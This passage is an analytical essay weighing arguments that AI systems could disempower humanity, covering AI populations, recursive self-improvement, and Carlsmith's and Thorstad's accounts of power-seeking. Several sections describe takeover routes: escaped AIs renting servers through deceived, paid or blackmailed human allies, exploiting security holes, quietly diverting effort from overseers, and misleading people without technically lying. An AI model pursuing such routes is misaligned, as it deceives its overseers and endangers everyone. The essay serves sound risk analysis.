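*Counting AGIs* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expects millions of instances that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, a leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. The AIs in that scenario are superintelligent, but speed would help less capable ones too. Some work can't be divided among copies, because each step depends on the result of the one before. A copy that thinks 50 times faster than a person could do a year of such reasoning in about a week, though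 it would still have to wait for experiments and deliveries.

A developer has to train a model in a skill only once, because the trained model can then be copied. A million copies can be running the same day, whereas every new surgeon has to be trained individually. If the copies can also share what they learn in use, they all improve together.

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) treats these advantages as a path to superintelligence. He expects further gains after AGI to come from duplicating AGIs that then cooperate, from AIs learning from one another as people do through culture, and from AIs improving their own training. On this view, the superintelligence might be a group whose members are individually unremarkable. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo suggests that developers may face a tradeoff between making each AI more intelligent and running more copies that are taught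 to cooperate on a larger scale. He thinks the second kind of system might be safer in one respect, because people could deploy it in more constrained ways.

Leonard Dung also relies on copying and speed, but his argument requires each system to be more capable. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), he argues that by 2100 people will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity and will do so, that some of this AI will be misaligned, and that some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity. He thinks "powerful AI" could be enough, meaning AI that is better than people in some domains that confer power, such as hacking, military strategy or scientific research. It need not be superintelligent, and his argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Such systems would process information faster than people, never tire and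 communicate almost instantly. The hardware that trained one could probably run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies.

Dung counts an AI as capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed if it tried. This makes the last step of his argument almost true by definition, but it also means that his first premise includes the claim that the AI would win. A reader who doubts that a million copies could beat the world's governments should reject that premise, even if they agree that people will build the copies.

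### What the argument still assumes

The AIs need broad competence. Ten million copies of a chess program are no more dangerous than one, and a population that could write software but couldn't negotiate, run a business or plan for setbacks would have trouble getting anything built. Karnofsky meets this requirement by assuming an AI that can do everything a remote worker does. A less complete system might be enough if people or other programs filled the gaps, but anyone arguing this would have to say what the gaps are and who or what would fill them.

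The assumption that the AIs share aims seems to me the hardest to defend, because Karnofsky uses it to answer the objection about a balance of power.

He argues that AIs spread across many companies and governments won't keep one another in check if the AIs have different goals from ours and are willing to work together, since what matters then is how their total number and resources compare with those of humans.

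Copies of one model might well have the same aims and still conflict. If each copy aims to keep itself running, or to finish the task its own user set, the copies are pursuing different outcomes and may compete for the same servers. The argument requires aims about the state of the world, so that any copy's success counts as success for all of them. It also requires either that models from different companies cooperate or that one model's copies outmatch all the rest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of a race to AGI could completely dominate the losers, and a rebellious population of AIs would face a similar difficulty if other AI populations stayed on our side.

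Coordination among the AIs is more plausible. Karnofsky compares them to people before a revolution, who mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks until they see a chance to win together. Copies of the same AI might coordinate better than people do, because each can predict fairly well what another would decide in the same position.

### Shared blind spots

If every copy has the same weaknesses, a million copies may do little better than one on a problem that one cannot solve. Suppose a copy has a 0.1% chance of finding a way past some defence. If 10,000 copies try and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^10,000, which is more than 99.99%. If the copies all succeed or fail together, the probability stays at 0.1%. Real copies would fall between these extremes, so the number of copies can badly overstate what the population can do. Shared weaknesses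 would also help defenders, because a trick that catches one copy will probably catch many others.

Copies need not remain alike, however. They can start from different information, specialize and learn from different experiences, and the cultural learning that Ngo describes would spread their discoveries. This reduces the problem, but it also weakens the case that copies would share aims, since experiences that change how a copy thinks might also change its goals. Human organizations get much of their strength from members who notice different things, but these differences also lead to disagreement.

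### Dependence on human-run infrastructure

The AIs run on servers that people own, power and can switch off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for them but doesn't find it very comforting. He expects them to look for an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies, whom the AIs might persuade, deceive, pay or blackmail, could rent the buildings in their own names. The AIs might also exploit security holes in a company's systems to appear to be working for it while using its machines for their own purposes.

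Keeping the number of AIs small would not necessarily help, in his view, because the world would then have plenty of spare computing power, which Carl Shulman compares to dry tinder waiting for sparks. One escaped AI could make a few copies of itself, recruit allies, earn money and rent more servers, and from outside this might look like an ordinary trading firm.

The 2025 figures suggest a limit on how many AIs could run in secret. On Denain and colleagues' median estimate, one H100-equivalent supports about 15 digital workers, so a secret cluster of 1,000 chips could run about 15,000, enough for a large organization but far short of a civilization. Running 300 million would take about 20 million chips, nearly 19 times OpenAI's estimated stock in 2025. More efficient software would reduce the number of chips needed, but for now a population that large would have to run mostly in data centres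 that people know about. To avoid being shut down, the AIs would then have to deceive the owners or count on people being unwilling to shut down systems they had come to rely on.

The AIs would also need a way to do physical work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI 2027, thinks the lack of physical embodiment will be the main limit on AGI's influence on the world once it exists in data centres, according to a summary of his interview with Rodriguez. Karnofsky expects companies and armies to provide much of this physical capacity by putting AIs in charge of robots, vehicles and drones. Until they do, AIs that killed everybody would soon lose their electricity, so their dependence on human workers matters more for extinction than for a takeover that leaves people at work.

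### Rights, wealth and position

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, denies that humans owe their power to individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from what millions of other people discovered, built and passed on. She adds that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

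This is a good objection to the idea that one AI slightly smarter than any person could take over the world. It also undermines Dung's claim that humans dominate other mammals because of their superior cognitive capacities, at least if he means the capacities of individuals. But it supports Karnofsky's argument, which is about a society of AIs. Grace allows that a set of AIs could together be more capable than a large number of people, and she guesses that AIs would be better than humans at absorbing information and coordinating.

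Grace's point about position is a stronger objection to his argument. What people can get from society depends on whether they have a job, a vote, property and others' trust. AIs may have none of these. Their owners would probably collect the money the AIs earned, so the AIs could do an enormous amount of valuable work without becoming more powerful. Grace argues that intelligence does not simply overcome such disadvantages. She notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. These examples are some evidence that individual intelligence brings limited power, but they are much weaker evidence about a coordinated population, because Mensa's members have never tried to seize power.

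Corporations are a closer comparison. Grace observes that they can do things no individual can, pursue goals that differ from ours and seek power, yet few people think they will end humanity. One difference is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. A population of AIs would have no such dissenters if its members shared the same aims, but it might have some if their aims differed.

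Karnofsky answers that AIs could use money and position without having any legal right to them. An ally could hold the property, a threatened chief executive could issue the orders, and firms would willingly hand over many decisions to save money. He thinks the AIs might end up with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one. But Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that showing AI could seize vast power is not enough to show that humans would be disempowered.

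Grace adds that both the amount of new cognitive labour and the share that AIs direct at their own goals matter. If OpenAI's 7 million digital workers could divert 0.1% of their effort without anyone noticing, they would have the equivalent of 7,000 people working on a takeover, against billions who were not. At the same rate, Karnofsky's several hundred million could divert the work of several hundred thousand. How much they could divert depends on how closely people watch them, and neither his arithmetic nor the 2025 version includes a figure for that.

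## Transformative AI and automated research as the premise

Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, whereas superintelligence and a large population of human-level AIs are defined by what the AI itself is like. Karnofsky defined it by its effects because in 2016 he was deciding which causes a philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, should support, and he wanted to know how many people a development would affect, and how deeply. In US policy, he had considered changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He thought AI might matter far more than that, so he compared it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, the most significant developments he could think of. Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing how large a change it meant, because other people call technologies "transformative" by much weaker standards.

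The definition's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on what the AI is like inside. A transformative system could lack consciousness and emotions, so proving that machines cannot think as people do would not show that transformative AI is impossible.

The premise is also easier to defend because any of the three routes in Karnofsky's longer definition would satisfy it. The routes are AI that replaces scientists, AI that does most paid work, and AI-based technology, such as autonomous weapons, that itself drives the transition. If each route had an independent 10% chance of success by some date, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 27%. In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, partly because he saw many possible paths to it, some of which would not reproduce most of what a brain does.

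### Levels of transformation

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) prefer the term "transformative AI" to "AGI" but find its existing definitions vague. One, for example, refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" with no criterion for what counts as radical. They propose that transformative changes are all practically irreversible, meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo them. Electricity qualifies, because trying to remove it now would disrupt health care and trade and probably kill a great many people. They distinguish three levels by how broad and how extreme the change is.

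| Level | What changes | Historical comparison | How AI might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare | Nuclear weapons | Wider use of existing surveillance tools, or drone swarms |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity | Automated decision-making across many industries |
| Radically transformative | Most of life, with radical changes in measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Automation of most economically relevant tasks, or of much of science |

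Karnofsky's term corresponds to the highest level, but the levels do not rank technologies by how dangerous they are. Nuclear weapons are at the lowest level because they mainly changed war and international relations, yet they could kill far more than 10 million people. Electricity changed almost everything without threatening human survival. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that surveillance tools might lead to robust authoritarianism, which would be an existential catastrophe if it never ended. They also warn that the lower levels need not come first, so a radical change may come without smaller ones before it.

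### Whether the argument is circular

Carlsmith objects that the concept of transformative AI describes the result and not the cause. AI that disempowered all humans would automatically count as transformative, since losing control of the world would be at least as significant as the industrial revolution. An argument from transformative AI to disempowerment could therefore seem circular.

The argument is not strictly circular. Disempowerment would be a transformation, but a transformation need not disempower or even harm anyone. The industrial revolution coincided with large gains in health and income. Someone can consistently believe that transformative AI is coming and that it will turn out well.

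The circularity can still return through the probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 40% chance, and 10 of those points come from scenarios in which AI seizes power. A second writer takes the 40% as a premise and argues that AI might therefore seize power. But 10 of the 40 points already depend on that conclusion, so they can't support it. A forecast based only on what AI could do in research or in ordinary jobs would avoid this.

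A more serious problem is that the premise doesn't explain how AI systems would prevail at step 4. Suppose we define a "killer storm" as one that kills 1,000 people. A town that hears a forecast of killer storms can expect deaths, but it doesn't know whether the wind or the sea will cause them, so it can't decide whether to strengthen its roofs or build a sea wall. Similarly, a funder can conclude from a forecast of transformative AI that AI deserves attention, which is what Karnofsky needed, but not how AI systems would prevail. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define their levels by an AI's potential to bring about change, because nobody can be sure of its effects in advance. To judge that potential, we have to know what the AI can do, so we still need a capability premise.

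### Research as the cause

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, which is AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He introduced the term partly to avoid the debate about AGI, since he thinks something narrower would be enough to make this century the most important in history. PASTA might be a collection of systems. Some would write papers or design manufacturing processes, others would check the results for errors, and "manager" AIs would divide up the work.

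It is debatable how much narrower PASTA is than AGI. Scientists also negotiate, teach and plan for setbacks, and an AI that did everything their work requires would meet many definitions of AGI. The definition of PASTA also leaves open how much faster science would go. AI that automated every research activity at great expense might barely change the pace, while millions of cheap, fast copies might multiply it many times over. The risk argument needs a speedup closer to the second case.

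Karnofsky thinks innovation is limited today by the number of human minds, which grows slowly. PASTA would remove this limit because some of its ideas would be about how to make more or better PASTA systems, which would then have more ideas. One strong ability could produce others in this way. An AI that was at first only good at research might discover training methods that made its successors good at strategy and persuasion, or invent weapons that made those skills less necessary. Bostrom's intelligence amplification superpower works similarly, but Karnofsky's argument requires less ability. He thinks matching humans at making more PASTA systems could be enough for explosive progress.

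PASTA fits both misuse arguments, in which people use the bioweapons or robot armies it invents, and misalignment arguments, in which it has aims of its own. Karnofsky imagines a system that gets a positive training signal whenever it gains control of more electric power, because this often accompanies technological progress. The system starts to seek electric power for its own sake, and nobody notices until it is quite powerful. If PASTA were a set of specialized tools with no aims of their own, the misalignment argument would fail at step 3, however fast the tools did science. This is why Carlsmith's concept also requires planning and strategic awareness.

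### What makes the loop grow or fade

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain why it might not. Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises as developers need less computation to train a model to a given level. Higher efficiency makes AI more capable (C), and more capable AI helps to find further improvements. With the number of researchers and the amount of hardware held fixed, the growth rate of A keeps rising if

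ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

Here Ȧ is the pace of improvement in A. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The first term measures how past progress directly affects further progress. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below 1, so steady growth has required more and more researchers. The second term measures the feedback through AI.

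Suppose a 1% rise in A directly raises the pace of improvement by 0.4%. It also makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability adds 0.2% to the pace, for another 0.4%. The pace therefore rises by 0.8%, which is less than the rise in A, so A keeps growing but its growth rate gradually falls. If AI then became twice as useful to researchers, the feedback through AI capability would double to 0.8% and the total would be 1.2%. The growth rate would then rise with each advance.

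The condition doesn't mention a level of intelligence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this explicit with a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly research becomes harder. Above 1, the effects of small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. This compounding can begin before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can also be rapid without it. An argument that relies on the loop therefore needs a premise about the research process as well as one about the AI. The same model might start a self-sustaining acceleration at a company with plenty of spare chips but not at one without them.

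The elasticities can also fall as the loop runs, because research needs human judgement, experiments and data as well as AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as its Claude models write more of the company's code. This is an instance of Amdahl's law. If review takes 20% of a project's time, making everything else instantaneous speeds the project up at most fivefold.

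Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very probably help with some parts of model training more than others, causing temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training depends on two algorithms, each of which uses one unit of computation. If AI makes the first 100 times as efficient but can't improve the second, training needs 1.01 units instead of 2. Overall efficiency almost doubles, but further work on the first algorithm would barely help. Money might relieve some bottlenecks, since more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for chips and data, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic feedback to be slower.

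Their distinction between narrow and broad capabilities matters most for a takeover argument. The loop needs only the narrow ability to improve algorithms. AI might improve rapidly at this, and at other work whose results are easy to check, such as coding and much of mathematics, without improving nearly as fast at anything else. Strategy and persuasion are much harder to check. So an AI that starts a runaway loop in AI research won't necessarily acquire Bostrom's other superpowers, although Cunningham and colleagues think progress in narrow tasks might eventually improve broader capabilities too.

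If we apply the replacement test by replacing PASTA with an AI that automates only AI research, step 1 becomes easier to believe. But step 4 then depends on the spillover, unless an ability close to coding, such as hacking, is enough to win. PASTA has less of this weakness because it can already do research on weapons and biology.

A self-sustaining loop could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. If AI capabilities doubled in a year, then in six months, then in three, and so on, they would become infinite within two years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, since finite systems typically run into limits and follow an S-shaped curve instead, and that nobody knows where those limits are for automated AI research. However, a risk argument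 doesn't need infinite growth. A single growth spurt could be enough if it carried one project far ahead of its rivals, and an S-curve could flatten out well above human level.

### Evidence on the strength of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on the loop by multiplying three quantities. The first is the return to research effort, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last is the response of capability to efficiency, about 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The middle quantity, r, is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the index. The loop sustains itself if

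1 × r × 6.5 > 1,

so r has to be at least 15%. They estimate that it has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, which means the feedback has roughly 60% of the strength it would need. They also see ample evidence that it has been getting stronger.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency, including one of tenfold a year. If we use that figure and keep the growth in research inputs at threefold, the first quantity becomes ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1. The required r falls to about 7%, which puts the estimate of 9% above the threshold. If research inputs grow tenfold and efficiency triples, the required r rises to about 32%. Two of the authors, writing for METR (2026), an organization that assesses risks from advanced AI, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended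 and rapid acceleration.

Much of the other evidence comes from the companies themselves.

| Finding | Who reports it |
|---|---|
| Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Productivity rose roughly fourfold with Claude Mythos Preview | Self-reported by Anthropic, from a survey |
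| The share of research computing used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months | Self-reported by OpenAI |
| AI makes technical workers 1.4 to 2 times as productive | Workers' own estimates, collected by METR |

Press reports differ on the first figure, and the title of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher one. Either way, the share of code Claude writes doesn't measure the share of research it does, and eight times as much code may bring far less than eight times as much progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that planners who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's coding figures are above half, but they don't show that the company has reached that point.

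The survey figures have a different weakness, which is that people find it difficult to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR cites its own research showing this in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside check on an Anthropic risk report. The 9% estimate has the same weakness, because Cunningham and colleagues based it on reported gains in engineers' productivity. METR also objects that Anthropic's argument misses the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

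Benchmarks avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. A good researcher needs this skill but must also choose promising questions, and human judgement may remain the bottleneck there.

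People who accept most of this evidence still expect different futures. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers it unlikely that the trend will stall, because no flattening is visible so far. This is weak evidence, because the early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear, with more repetition and waste as developers add agents and computing power. The calibration is compatible with this view for now, since it puts the feedback below the self-sustaining level, but it gives less support to the prediction that the loop will stay there.

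### How the date moves with the concept

Forecasts differ greatly depending on which capability concept they use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which was largely drafted by language models and checked by RAND researchers, compares several forecasts.

| What has to happen | Central estimate |
|---|---|
| AI meets set criteria for "weak" or "strong" AGI, as on the forecasting site Metaculus | About five years from 2025 |
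| Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The last two dates are medians from the same 2023 survey of AI researchers, and they are 69 years apart. The RAND report says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. That may explain part of the gap, but some of it is probably inconsistency. Carlsmith noticed the same problem in a 2017 survey. Depending on the wording, experts gave a median chance of over 30% or over 50% that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066, but only 3% or 10% for full automation of labour by then. The RAND report says that even within one definition, a change of wording can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

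The 2023 survey is also too old to reflect the systems of 2025 and 2026. Its median dates were earlier than those in the survey conducted one year before, by 13 years for the "every task" question and by 48 years for full automation. The gap between the answers to the two questions is more informative than either date. A writer who took the probability of "AGI by 2050" from one question and used it in an argument that required the other would be badly wrong about step 1.

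Transformative AI is especially hard to date because it is defined by its effect on the world. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI might cause a series of transformative changes instead of a single step, in which case no one year would mark its arrival. Takeover could also come before any of these changes. The RAND report separates capability, deployment and societal transformation, and Carlsmith points out that disempowering humanity doesn't require any particular rate of economic growth. A company that kept its best systems for its own research could develop the capability, with its dangers, before the public saw much deployment or transformation.

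## Agentic, planning, strategically aware systems

An AI could automate science without having any reason to seek power, so anyone making an argument about misaligned AI also has to explain why the system would act against people. Carlsmith includes part of that explanation in the three conditions that define an APS system.

### The three conditions

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The system can consist of many smaller systems, as long as together they almost fully automate the tasks. A large population of AIs might therefore meet the condition as a group even if no single AI did.

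Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. An AI doesn't need the same mental machinery as a person, as long as what it does is similar enough for us to predict its behaviour in the same way. It also doesn't need to maximize a mathematical function, have long-term goals, plan all the time, modify itself or keep learning after training. Even a system that can only answer questions could qualify. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill don't qualify, because they produce predictable results without using a model of those results.

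A system is strategically aware if the models it uses to plan represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power. Such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use these predictions in its plans.

Some familiar systems meet only part of this definition. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and MuZero, which learns its own model of each game it plays, are both agentic planners, but they lack strategic awareness because they model only their games. Carlsmith thinks some self-driving cars also plan, but model the world too poorly to qualify. A language model like GPT-3 may write an excellent business plan, but this isn't agentic planning unless the model chose its words to promote some objective. Carlsmith leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays the video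 game StarCraft, is an agentic planner. It follows flexible strategies over long periods, but it is unclear from its play alone whether it represents their long-term consequences, so it can be hard to tell whether a system plans.

### How the six premises use the conditions

Carlsmith doesn't match his conditions to his premises one by one, but his reasoning suggests the following matches.

| Premise (by 2070) | What it mainly relies on |
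|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | All three conditions, by definition |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | The usefulness of planning and awareness |
| 3. Building APS systems that never seek unintended power is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | Planning and awareness |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, doing perhaps $1 trillion of damage | Planning and awareness for the attempt, advanced capability for the damage |
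| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | Advanced capability |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | None of the three |

In premise 2, Carlsmith assumes that people will want to automate tasks that confer power, and asks whether they will do it with systems that plan and understand power. He expects they will, mainly because running a company or a scientific experiment seems to benefit from both abilities. Training a general planner might also be the most efficient way to automate many tasks, and the abilities might appear even in systems that weren't designed to have them.

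Premises 3 and 4 depend on a link between having bad objectives and seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that should send electricity to two towns but, in certain storms, supplies only one. People may suffer badly, but the AI doesn't threaten anyone's future. It would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted removal from the grid. An AI that plans and has strategic awareness can recognize that such steps would help it achieve its objectives.

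In one experiment, OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to control the blocks and ramps in their simulated world, and the hiders learned to lock ramps away before the seekers could reach them. This shows that AIs can learn to seize resources without a direct reward for doing so. But OpenAI wasn't trying to discourage the behaviour, so the experiment is weak evidence about systems whose developers train them not to seek power.

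### Why not a stronger threshold?

Carlsmith wants to identify systems whose power-seeking is worth taking seriously as a possible route to the disempowerment of all humans. He doesn't think such a system has to be AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. An AI that surpassed everyone at hacking and military strategy but couldn't write a decent novel would fail the usual definitions of all three terms, yet it could still be dangerous if it tried to seize power.

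He also finds the terms unclear. People use "AGI" for human-level AI, for a human-like ability to learn, or for a method of building systems, and sometimes they just mean "the big AI thing". The usual contrast with "narrow AI" tends to confuse the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. For "human-level AI", he prefers the meaning based on automating nearly all human work. This would also be his preferred precise threshold for the risk argument, but he thinks the threats could arise even if AI doesn't reach it. Some people define superintelligence as exceeding the abilities of all human civilization, which is also hard to pin down, partly because those abilities change over time. He sets "transformative AI" aside because the term describes the result he is trying to forecast.

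Carlsmith leans towards a low threshold, with conditions that are necessary for danger, and doubts that any good threshold would also be sufficient. A reader who uses his 65% estimate for the first premise therefore can't also assume that the systems it covers would win a conflict with humans.

### From a type of system to a list of prerequisites

In 2021, Carlsmith expected that an APS system with problematic objectives would by default seek power in at least some circumstances. He later decided this idea was too vague, because an AI can have some incentive to seek power and a stronger reason not to. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he replaces the single type of system with three groups of prerequisites.

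- Agency: the AI can make and compare plans, its behaviour on this occasion comes from a plan, it sticks to the plan, and the plans it considers include ways of gaining power.
- Motivation: it cares about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.
- Incentive: its best plan for seeking power looks better to it, all things considered, than its best alternative.

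The agency prerequisites are a more detailed version of planning and strategic awareness. An AI might fail to meet them because it can plan but isn't acting on a plan at the time, or because it abandons its plan halfway. It might also never consider seizing power, even if it would have liked the idea. Carlsmith's 2024 essay compares this last case to a guiltless sociopath who never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour.

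The motivation prerequisites demand more than the 2021 definition, which didn't require long-term objectives. An AI with ten minutes to finish some code might find stolen computing power useful but have no time to steal it. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AI that cares about the unlimited future, though an AI that helps a company grow over five years would need a fairly long horizon. He thinks existing agents meet many of the agency and motivation prerequisites, at least weakly, but he is less sure that even superintelligent agents would meet the incentive prerequisite by default.

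Advanced capability now matters through its effect on an AI's incentives rather than as a separate condition, because the AI's abilities help determine which plans are available to it and how likely they are to succeed.

### When power is easy to get

The inequality used earlier for superintelligence compared a bid for power with continued cooperation. It used the chance of success (p), the value of winning (W), the value of failing (F) and the value of cooperating (C). Carlsmith's 2024 essay adds what he calls inhibitions, the AI's dislike of things it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing. If we write I for the size of that dislike, a simple version of his condition is

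p(W − I) + (1 − p)F > C.

One of Bostrom's examples is an AI that takes over the world to keep checking that it has made a single paperclip. Suppose the AI is already 99.5% sure that the paperclip exists, and that controlling the world would make it certain. If certainty is worth 100 to it, then W is 100 and C is 99.5. If the takeover fails, people shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip, so F is 0. Without any inhibitions, the AI should try only if its chance of success is above 99.5%, so a 1% chance of failure would deter it.

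If the AI can win easily and in many ways, however, it no longer matters how bad failure would be, as with a superintelligence, and an AI with many routes to power can probably find one that doesn't trigger its inhibitions. An AI with a strong aversion to lying, for example, might find a way to mislead people that didn't meet its own definition of a lie. Almost any advantage from controlling the world, however small, is then enough reason to take control. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for expecting AI takeover depend heavily on this assumption of easy victory, and that their conclusion becomes much less clear if we weaken the assumption even somewhat.

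Relative power already mattered at step 4, where the systems have to prevail. On the revised account, it also matters at step 3, because it affects whether they have reason to try. The same AI with the same goals might cooperate if computers are secure and laboratories are well guarded, but rebel if they aren't. We therefore can't tell from an AI's own properties alone whether it would seek power.

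Even an easy victory might not be worth having. Carlsmith points out that you might accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom as a gift but not want it if you could get it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. Some readers who commented on the 2024 essay disagreed about the value of cooperating, which is C in the inequality. One thought C was large, because an AI that wanted paperclips could sell its labour and lawfully buy a huge number of them without the losses and risks of a war. Another thought C was close to zero, because they expected AIs to share so few of our values that even the best peaceful option would be worth almost nothing to them. C depends on what the AI wants and what people offer it, and the AI's level of capability doesn't determine either of these.

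A single AI that can easily conquer the world is also an extreme case. Carlsmith thinks we may well avoid it, because the first superintelligence would probably arrive among many slightly weaker AIs, some of which could help guard it. But we would then depend on those AIs. The AIs might join forces against us, or each might stop taking instructions at around the same time without any agreement. Carlsmith thinks dependence on many AIs is much harder to avoid than vulnerability to a single one. But an argument for catastrophe from many AIs also has to explain why so many would be misaligned and why they would cooperate or rebel at around the same time.

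### How advanced is "advanced"?

Carlsmith admits that his first condition is imprecise. An AI slightly better than the best human persuader might count as advanced on a loose reading, while a strict reading might require it to automate a whole country's military strategy. How much power a task confers also changes with technology and society. Hacking, for example, confers more power when computers rather than people run factories and weapons.

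He replies that readers can substitute a more precise definition, because little of his discussion depends on the details. This is reasonable for premises 2 and 3, which concern whether people will want such systems and whether they can control what the systems aim at, but less convincing for premises 1 and 5. APS systems are likely to arrive sooner if the definition is loose, and more likely to overpower humans if it is strict, so someone who used the loose definition for premise 1 and the strict one for premise 5 would overestimate the risk.

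A system's advanced skills also have to be the ones it uses to gain power. As Carlsmith notes, a great hacker who writes badly isn't very threatening if he seeks power through journalism. The revised account is better here because it depends on how likely the AI's best plan is to succeed. Nobody can calculate that precisely either, but it is easier to investigate than whether the AI is "advanced". For example, security researchers can test a system against a particular set of defences.

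### Would most goals lead to power-seeking?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the claim that bad objectives lead to dangerous power-seeking. He separates three claims that people often treat as one:

1. Some things, such as money, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. A wide range of agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

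The risk argument depends on claim 3, but many writers give reasons only for claim 1. Thorstad uses himself as an example. He hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. More money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

Carlsmith observes that few people devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Much human restraint may therefore come from the effort and the low odds, which wouldn't hold back an AI that could win easily. This is only a partial answer, because collecting a cheque, unlike robbing a bank, hurts nobody. The revised account can treat the scruples Thorstad points to as inhibitions or as reasons to value cooperation. He and Carlsmith now seem fairly close on what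 a defender of the argument has to show, and their remaining dispute is largely about whether developers will manage to give AIs lasting scruples.

Thorstad expects some misalignment. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but the risk argument requires something far worse, such as an AI that hardly minds disempowering people. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models don't interpret instructions as literally as the AIs in older thought experiments, but weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do. An agent with terrible aims could give the same answer, and Thorstad notes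 that such agents may have incentives to deceive us.

Other researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the norm. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who define an agent's power in a situation s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

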